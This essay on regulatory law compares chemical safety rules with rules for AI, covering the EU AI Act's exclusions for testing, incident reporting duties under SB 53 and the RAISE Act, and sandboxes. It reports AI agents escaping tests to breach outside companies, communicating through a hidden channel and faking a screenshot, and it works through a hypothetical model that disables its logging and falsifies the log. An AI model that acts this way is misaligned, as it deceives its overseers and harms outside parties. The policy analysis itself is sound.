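Congress adopted the Delaney Clause for food additives in 1958 and a similar clause for colourings in 1960. If an additive causes cancer "in man or animal", the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must treat it as unsafe, however small the risk to people. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court refused to make an exception for a dye whose estimated cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion.

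In January 2025 the FDA applied the clause to Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and some medicines. The FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) relies on two long feeding studies, published together in 1987, in which male rats on a diet of up to 4% dye developed thyroid tumours. Mice, gerbils, dogs and female rats did not get the tumours. The dye appears to raise a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than people. Male rats could eat 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without the hormone effects linked to the tumours, which is about 143 times the highest amount the FDA expected anyone to consume.

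The FDA banned the dye although it concluded that the dye met its ordinary safety standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". It declined to convene a scientific advisory committee because nobody seriously disputed that the rats had developed cancer. Food companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug companies have a year longer.

Such a rule leaves companies little to argue about, but the FDA was slow to apply it. In 1990 the agency decided that the dye caused cancer in male rats and banned it from cosmetics. It allowed the dye in food for another 35 years, and acted only after consumer groups petitioned for a ban.

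### Saccharin and the wrong kind of bladder

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin under the Delaney Clause, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in male rats that ate a diet of 5% saccharin. For a person, that dose is equivalent to hundreds of cans of diet drink a day. Critics of earlier studies had blamed an impurity, so the Canadians fed the impurity to other rats separately, and it did not cause the tumours. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the public objected strongly to the ban. Congress suspended it and instead required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

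Later research explained the tumours. Rat urine contains a lot of protein and calcium phosphate, and high doses of saccharin make it form a deposit that damages the bladder lining. The cells multiply to repair the damage, which makes tumours more likely. Human urine has a different composition. Monkeys given saccharin for up to 24 years had no bladder tumours, and large studies of people found no clear increase in bladder cancer. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label.

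The warning on saccharin was a false positive, but the rat experiments were sound. Saccharin did cause tumours in rats, and repeating the experiment with more rats would only have confirmed it. The mistake was inferring a risk to people from the results in rats. Congress kept the harm from that mistake fairly small by choosing a label over a ban. Under the Delaney Clause alone, saccharin would have stayed banned even after the discovery that the tumours depended on features of rat urine, because the clause applies to any additive that causes cancer in animals.

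### Lead in petrol

The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages over five years. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

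Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous at high concentrations or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but the companies questioned how much car exhaust added to the lead people already took in from food and old paint. The EPA could not settle this with a single experiment. Almost everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group to compare, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses.

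The agency therefore combined several kinds of evidence, each of which could make up for a weakness in the others. Researchers can control the dose in animal studies, but have to extrapolate the results to people. Population studies show what happens to people in ordinary life, but a correlation may have another cause. Clinical studies measure human responses accurately, but cannot fully reproduce polluted city air.

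Judge J. Skelly Wright held that danger depends on both the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of severe harm can justify a rule. The EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data if it explained them, but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The EPA's judgement held up well, since the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as the use of leaded petrol declined.

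### Antibiotics in animal feed

European law also allows regulators to act before harm is proven, under the *precautionary principle*. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the world's only producer, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002).

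Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how thin the evidence was. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had pressed for action, and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock before it made a full assessment. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

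The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It said that officials do not need conclusive evidence, but cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They must first have independent experts carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the data allow. They may depart from the experts' advice only for reasons of the same scientific quality, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. The court also took into account that resistance is almost impossible to reverse, which made waiting for better data more dangerous.

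These conditions were looser in practice than they sound. The committee never gave a formal opinion on the rat study, and the court excused this because officials already knew enough to interpret the study themselves.

### How large a risk from benzene?

Sometimes regulators have good evidence of harm to people, but only at much higher doses than most people encounter. Studies in the 1970s linked benzene, an industrial chemical, to leukaemia in workers who had breathed large amounts. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the legal workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, but it assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

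In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. The leading opinion said that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, though it did not need scientific certainty or an exact figure for the risk. The opinion said a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be.

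OSHA might have met this test if it had estimated the risk. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers, which is close to the court's example of a risk that might be significant. But OSHA had rejected the witness's estimate and offered none of its own.

In 1987 the agency reissued the same limit, this time with an estimate that a career of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The second rule was much better justified than the first. But if the estimate was even roughly right, the delay was a serious false negative, because workers had spent nine years under a limit that was far too high.

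The justices also suggested how an agency could act on incomplete evidence. It could set a limit at the level where it had good evidence of risk, and require monitoring and medical tests below that level. The results would show whether the limit was too high.

### One electrician's lung cancer

Courts require more evidence when a plaintiff claims that a substance harmed him personally. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had often put his hands into transformer fluid that turned out to contain PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. He had also smoked for about eight years. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers.

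In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been entitled to exclude testimony from Joiner's experts, who relied partly on studies of infant mice. Researchers had injected massive, concentrated doses into the mice, whereas Joiner was an adult who had touched much weaker fluid. The mice had also developed a different type of cancer, and no study had found that exposure led to cancer in adult mice or any other species. The court faulted Joiner's side for failing to explain how the experts drew conclusions about him from these mice, but it did not reject animal studies in general.

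Congress had already banned most production and sale of PCBs in 1978. The two decisions are consistent, because a legislature can ban a substance that might harm some people, while a plaintiff has to show that it probably harmed him in particular. Likewise, an experiment on pricing software might justify a rule for all shops but be too remote to prove that one shop's program had overcharged its customers.

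### A duty to report bad results

Chemicals law also requires companies to report worrying results long before anyone has enough evidence for a ban. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) sets out the main duty under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the EPA, in practice within 30 days, if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk.

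The reporting duty covers what a company has learned and does not require it to run tests or search for information. But EPA guidance treats a company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position would know, so it cannot avoid the duty by ignoring a report it already has. Employees who manage the reporting can be personally liable, according to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*.

The EPA considers a risk substantial if its seriousness and probability make it a considerable concern. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the agency gives little weight to how many people encounter the chemical. A company may therefore have to report tumours in rats even if it believes its customers are safe. Toxicologists often choose high doses to bring out harmful effects, so many of the reported results resemble behaviour that testers deliberately elicit from AI systems. California's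 AI law, by contrast, exempts deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it.

Companies have not always reported results when required to. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for those that handed over results they should have reported earlier, and received more than 10,000 submissions. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

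Regulators may soon use more evidence from computer models. In its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, EPA promises to update its guidance to cover testing methods that do not use animals, including computer models. Chemical companies may therefore have to decide when a simulation alone is worrying enough to report.

### Carrying a pricing result from the laboratory to the market

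In 2006 the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme published a method for deciding whether a tumour in animals matters for people. Assessors first establish the chain of events that produces the tumour, then ask whether any step is impossible in people. If none is, they ask whether differences in dose or biology still make the tumour very unlikely. The chain of events for saccharin does not occur in people because human urine does not form the deposit involved. For Red No. 3, people are much less sensitive than rats to the hormone change that leads to the tumour.

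Economists can describe a similar chain for pricing programs. To collude in the way Calvano and colleagues found, each program has to observe its rival's price, learn that a price cut leads to a price war, and give enough weight to future profit to avoid one. The researchers' tests with memoryless and short-sighted programs support this mechanism, and a regulator could check for the same steps in a real market. This kind of collusion is unlikely if shops cannot see each other's prices or their programs consider only the next sale.

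For pricing algorithms, the closest equivalent to a high dose is a setting unusually favourable to high prices, with few sellers, stable demand and plenty of time to learn. Researchers have better evidence from such settings than from ordinary markets, just as they had better evidence on benzene at high doses than at ordinary ones before 1980. The problem is smaller for language models, which need far less time to reach high prices.

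Replication helps most when it varies something that might have caused the result. Researchers have found that both Q-learning programs and language models set high prices, which is more persuasive than more runs of one program. But many of these experiments use the same simple formula for customer demand. If real customers behave differently in a way that matters, all of those experiments could be misleading. The saccharin studies in rats had a similar weakness, because they all depended on the chemistry of rat urine, which differs from that of human urine.

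The evidence is weakest on whether laboratory results carry over to the field. The German petrol study fits what the experiments would predict, but the researchers had no access to the stations' software, so they could not check whether it went through the same steps as the programs in the laboratory.

If lawmakers applied the standards for chemicals to pricing software, the existing experiments would probably have these results:

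| Standard | Probable result for pricing software |
|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | A ban on any program that has colluded in a test |
| Section 8(e) | A developer reports collusion that it finds in its own product |
| *Ethyl* | A modest rule, if the regulator explains its reasoning |
| *Pfizer* | Precautions, after an independent scientific assessment |
| Benzene | No new limit until someone estimates the risk in real markets |
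| *Joiner* | No expert testimony against a shop whose program nobody has tested |

A Delaney-style ban would be the worst fit. Researchers can probably get almost any capable learning program to collude in some simulated market, so the ban would cover many programs that compete normally in use. A reporting duty is much easier to defend, because it costs little and would show regulators which products to examine.

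### Where software differs from chemicals

Several writers have proposed regulating software more like medicine. Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs because people can often see that they work but can't explain how. He proposed a federal agency that could require approval before the riskiest ones go on sale. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). They wanted developers of large AI models to show that their products are safe, and regulators to keep monitoring the models after release.

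The comparison is weakest where the product keeps changing. Benzene has not changed since OSHA regulated it in 1978, so old studies of it are still useful. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 earned very different profits with the same instructions, so a regulator that spent five years studying GPT-4 would have learned little about GPT-5.2.

The FDA already has a way to regulate AI medical devices whose software changes after approval. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a pricing program could require the developer to repeat a collusion test after each major update. This would work less well for a shop that rents a general language model,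 because the shop may not know when the model changes.

A pricing program's behaviour can also depend heavily on its competitor's program, as Calvano and colleagues found when they switched the programs' partners, whereas a chemical's effect on one rat does not depend on what other rats have eaten. A label that called a program "safe" could therefore be wrong as soon as a competitor bought different software. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use.

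In other ways software is easier to study. Toxicologists have to use rats in place of people, but an investigator can test an exact copy of a shop's pricing program as many times as she likes. The remaining uncertainty is whether the simulated market behaves like the real one. She could reduce it by asking the shop to make small, random price cuts in its real market and recording how competitors respond. Customers would have little reason to object to this experiment, whereas researchers could not deliberately expose people to lead to settle the dispute in *Ethyl*.

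Lawmakers could also copy a safeguard in the Clean Air Act. Before banning a fuel additive outright, the EPA had to find that its likely replacement would be less dangerous. If a government banned learning programs from setting prices, some shops might go back to doing so by hand, but others might all hire the same pricing service, which could make it easier for them to coordinate. The regulator would need to compare that risk with the risk from learning programs before imposing the ban.

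## When duties begin: research, testing and release

An American chemical company has to report alarming results from its own laboratory, but an AI developer's duties often depend on whether its model is still being tested. Lawmakers made this distinction partly to leave researchers alone and partly because they borrowed from product-safety law, which traditionally applies once a product reaches buyers. The distinction made sense while untested software stayed on the developer's own machines. Since the breaches of summer 2026, lawyers have disagreed about whether the European Union's main AI law applied to the agents involved.

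### Two exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the law's scope, excludes some scientific research and most work before release. Paragraph 6 exempts AI that a developer built and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before the developer places the AI on the market or puts it into service. Placing AI on the market means first making it available in the EU. Putting an AI system into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU, in either case for its intended purpose.

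The EU AI Act's exclusion for scientific research is narrow because it covers only systems with no other purpose. If a university trains a small model to lie solely to study how lying develops, the Act does not apply. A company that uses its best commercial model to help design the next one is also doing research, but the Act still covers that model because it has other uses. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms this.

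Deciding which research counts as scientific is harder. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) draws on the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. He suggests considering both the scale and the purpose of AI research, but acknowledges that neither is a reliable guide. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet plainly scientific, and a small discovery about how models learn may end up in a product the following year.

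The exclusion in paragraph 8 does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. The exception is meant for planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a system on real patients. An agent that escapes also acts in the real world, but its developer never planned a trial there.

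The exclusion covers some tests less clearly. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Gemini model that hacked three companies did so in a test, after finding information online and guessing passwords. A developer that lets its test agents use the internet has a weaker claim to be testing in a laboratory than one whose agents break out of a sealed network. Even if the exclusion applies, paragraph 8 requires testers to follow other EU law, including the rules on computer crime and personal data.

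### Models that work only for their developer

A company can use a model for real work long before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo argues that the testing exclusion ends when such internal use begins, because the Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service.

The Act treats *systems* and *models* differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, but it applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, only once a company places them on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes any still in research or prototyping. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not yet cover its unreleased model, however much the developer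 uses it internally.

Pistillo makes a good case that the Act would cover most internal use of models. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service, and a model can do little useful work without such a system. Otherwise the Act would cover a weak, specialised program that a company uses in-house but not a far more capable general-purpose model used in the same way.

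But the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption probably would not cover a model that writes much of the code for a developer's products, but it might cover one that only summarises meetings. Coverage also depends on where a system is used. An American company that uses a system only in California is not using it in the EU, though it may still be covered if staff in Europe use the system or its output.

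Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that the boundary between exempt research and internal use is unclear. They also point out that a model in internal use may change continuously rather than in separate versions, which would leave a regulator no obvious moment to check it.

### Duties that reach back into development

Developers have further duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act if their models pose a *systemic risk*, which roughly means that the models are among the most capable and could cause harm across the EU. These developers must carry out adversarial testing and must assess and reduce systemic risks, whether the risks come from a model's development, release or use. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

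The word "development" suggests that duties start before release, since a developer can hardly reduce the risks of building a model once it is built. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of its training, until the model is retired. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described this reading a year earlier, so the Commission did not invent it for the summer's breaches.

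However, under Recital 97, developers' duties apply "once" they place a model on the market. The two passages can be reconciled if a developer that releases a model must have dealt with the risks of developing it. On that reading, a developer might not owe these duties for a model it never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

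### The AI Office and the summer's breaches

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and seek to have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and the Commission can fine developers. Just before these powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models was small.

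In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent developers formal requests for information. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

The inquiry had not become a formal investigation by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

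Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Act applies at all, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays its main quotations. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaping agent had been put into service. His reading fits the text well. A company puts a system into service by supplying or using it for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The companies can also cite the European Commission's public guide *Scope and objectives*, which states that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation".

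A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The OpenAI breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission's comparison of such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory is a good argument for a rule, but Article 2 of the Act ends the testing exclusion when a company releases a system or puts it to use, and does not mention accidents that affect outsiders.

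The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a better argument, that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the escape is evidence that the developer had not met its Article 55 duty to properly assess a risk arising from development, even if the escape itself did not break the Act. The Commission would then want to know what the developer had written about escapes before the test, and whether it changed anything after earlier warnings.

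This argument still depends on which models the duties covered. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributes the "broadest confirmed role" in the breach to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The testing exclusion would not protect later tests of a model that OpenAI had already released in the EU. For the research model, the Commission would first need to win the argument about internal use.

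Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if those risks are acceptable. That makes it harder for either company to say it did not expect questions about testing. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 excludes.

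The dates may also limit any fine. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A case about risk assessments that were still inadequate in August 2026 would be legally safer than one about the July attack alone.

Some of the AI Office's strongest powers would also do little here. It cannot usefully recall a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what precautions they can require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

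### Reporting an incident in Europe

A developer's duty to report does not depend on whether it did anything wrong, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of fault. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, mostly concerns physical harm, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, but also includes "serious harm to property or the environment". Stealing test answers does not fit easily into any of these categories, though damage to a company's servers might count as harm to property. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it, but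 that developers may not have to report future incidents.

The Commission appears to have taken a position on this already. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about the attack on RubyGems in May, which also began in a test. If the Act requires a report about an escape during testing, the testing exclusion cannot cover everything that happens in a test. OpenAI could reply that it could not have reported the attack because it had not yet discovered it.

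### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly. Both cover developers of *frontier models*, which in California means general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The New York legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
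| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

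In California, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million. The state penalties are small for companies of this size.

Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court is known to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

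A federal replacement would not necessarily cover internal use. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper note that regulators could request a developer's code and data under the bill, but could not enforce the bill against a system the developer uses only internally.

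### Three acts of deception

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so loss of control alone would not qualify the more than 80 cases that California says OpenAI has admitted. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the harm requirement among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns.

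In the remaining kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. These include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

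Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model will deceive its supervisors. Testers tell the model to leave on a program that records its actions, and give it a task it can finish only by switching that program off. The model switches the program off and writes a false entry in the log. The developer does not have to report this, even if its engineers find the result frightening, because they designed the test to elicit this behaviour.

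A month later, the same model is repairing code for the developer's engineers. It switches off the recording program to finish sooner and falsifies the log again. The exclusion no longer applies, because nobody is testing the model. The developer must still decide whether the act showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer might argue that the risk had not increased, since it had already seen the tendency in its own test.

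That argument should fail. Suppose the engineers had concluded from the test that the model would do this in only one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks. If they were right, the chance of seeing it in the first 1,000 tasks was only about 1%, so seeing it that early is strong evidence that their estimate was far too low. Accepting the developer's argument would also let a company reduce its duty to report by finding a danger in a test and then using the model anyway.

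A model being tested on how well it can hack a simulated company might break into a real one, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena applied the state definition to that breach. They thought the exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception or an attack on an outside company. But they doubted that the incident met the other conditions.

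An agent can break through a barrier without hiding what it is doing, so one doubt was whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The case for deception has grown stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, because OpenAI later described agents communicating through a hidden channel. A court would still need to know whether the agents used the channel to avoid monitoring or only to share work.

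The larger doubt was about catastrophic risk. The breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more dangerous, so better hacking alone may not be enough. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophe, and the breach was such an attack. A cautious developer would report it, though one that didn't would have a credible defence.

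Other alarming behaviour could fall outside the definition because it is deceptive or dangerous but not both. METR, which examined the Hugging Face breach, once asked a model to update a web app, and the model submitted a screenshot of a fake version. The model clearly deceived METR, but METR is an outside evaluator and the task was harmless.

### What developers have to disclose anyway

California's largest developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, so an excluded test result can still reach the public. They must also publish a general plan for assessing catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith does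 not break this rule.

The legislature did not specify which tests developers must run or how much detail the summaries must contain. A company could describe the falsified log in two sentences, and the state would not automatically receive the underlying data. A company that never tested for deception would have no result to summarise, though its published plan might make the omission obvious.

The public learns much less about a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so the public might never hear about the first falsified log if the model in the example never went on sale.

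Officials would not learn much more from incident reports. The state's form requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Without those details, officials could not tell whether the escape was nearly unavoidable or due to carelessness.

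### Should designed tests stay exempt?

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 tests designed to provoke deception, and the model deceives the testers in 2% of them. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to file up to 400 incident reports, depending on how many showed a catastrophic risk. Officials could easily overlook an important one, and the developer could avoid most of the paperwork by running easier tests. A model's behaviour under extreme provocation may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

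However, the exclusion removes some of the earliest evidence of a new danger. It also depends on what a test was "designed to elicit", which the developer decides. A company could describe its tests so broadly that almost any deception during them would count as something it was looking for. The phrase "this behavior" is ambiguous too, because it could mean deception in general or the specific kind being tested for. If testers are looking for false log entries and the model instead copies itself to another computer and hides the copy, the exclusion applies under the first reading but perhaps not under the second. Lawmakers could prevent many disputes over this by requiring developers to record the purpose of each test before running it.

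Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much officials are likely to learn about a risk from an incident. They would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They point out that officials often need a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or an incident raised the risk of catastrophe, so it makes little sense to require proof of both first. For less urgent matters, they suggest periodic reports, which could combine results and leave out companies' names.

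Periodic reports would suit designed tests well. Every three months, a developer could state how often its models deceived testers, how strongly the testers had provoked them and whether the rate was rising. One table would then replace 400 incident reports. Officials would also need a description of the tests, because a developer that tests harder will usually find more deception, and ranking developers by rate alone would favor those with the least demanding tests.

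Developers should have to report more quickly when an agent leaves its test environment without permission. Lawmakers could require a brief notice within days, whether or not the agent deceived anyone, and a full report after the developer has contained the problem. Developers with secure test environments would have few notices to file. The same rule would cover prototypes, internal models and released models, so developers would not have to determine when testing ended before notifying the authorities.

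## Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product on real customers, under conditions agreed with a regulator and with some of the usual rules relaxed. It could help show whether a harm seen in a laboratory also occurs in use, before many people use the product. This only works if the harm can appear in a small, short trial with one company.

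Suppose an insurer has a chatbot that learns from experience which replies lead customers to buy. Researchers have shown in simulations that such chatbots can learn to frighten people into buying cover they don't need. The insurer applies to a sandbox and describes the product, its benefits and its risks. If the regulator accepts, the two agree on a written test plan. Under the plan, the chatbot may serve 1,000 customers over six months, and may sell only policies that customers can cancel for a full refund. Another 1,000 customers, chosen at random, deal with human staff.

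During the trial, the regulator might suspend a rule that a human adviser must approve every sale, or promise not to fine the insurer for breaches if it keeps to the plan. The insurer sends regular reports to the regulator, which can stop the test. At the end, the insurer submits an exit report. If the chatbot's customers bought far more unsuitable cover than the other customers did, the laboratory result also holds for this product, and the insurer has to fix the chatbot before selling through it normally.

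### What Britain's sandbox did for firms and customers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016, mainly for financial start-ups. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that 146 firms applied in the first year, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to testing. Many received a restricted licence that covered only the test. About 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first round were preparing a wider launch.

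In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the first five groups of firms to enter the sandbox, between 2016 and 2019, and compared firms already in it with firms that would enter later. Entry raised the amount of capital a firm attracted by about 15%, and the chance of raising any capital in a given quarter by about half, from roughly 6% to 9%. The change in the chance of raising capital is easier to interpret, because these firms raised nothing in most quarters. They also found that 75% of sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms outside.

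The difference in survival may partly reflect which firms the FCA chose. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found that participants did better than similar firms, but found no evidence that they did better after the sandbox than before. That suggests the FCA was good at picking promising firms. But their funding comparison covered only 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. They found stronger evidence that other start-ups in the same industries benefited. After a competitor joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered those industries and raised money.

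Neither study measured whether customers lost money or bought unsuitable products. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers. A firm's survival is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a lender that overcharges its customers may well outlast one that doesn't. Researchers would need to compare complaints, refunds and losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside, and no known study has done this. The FCA requires applicants to have safeguards and a way to compensate customers, but does not itself insure customers against losses.

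### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one national AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2027, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act.

A company and the national authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before release. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product meets the Act's requirements. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. The authority can suspend the test if the risk cannot be reduced.

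The authority may not fine a company for breaking the AI Act during the trial if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage it causes, so a customer who lost money through the insurer's chatbot could still sue under ordinary liability law. The company is protected from fines under other laws only if the authority responsible for those laws also helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on how to comply.

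Article 58 leaves the detailed rules for sandboxes to the European Commission and requires specific safeguards when a sandbox includes real-world tests. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, such as detecting disease, under strict conditions.

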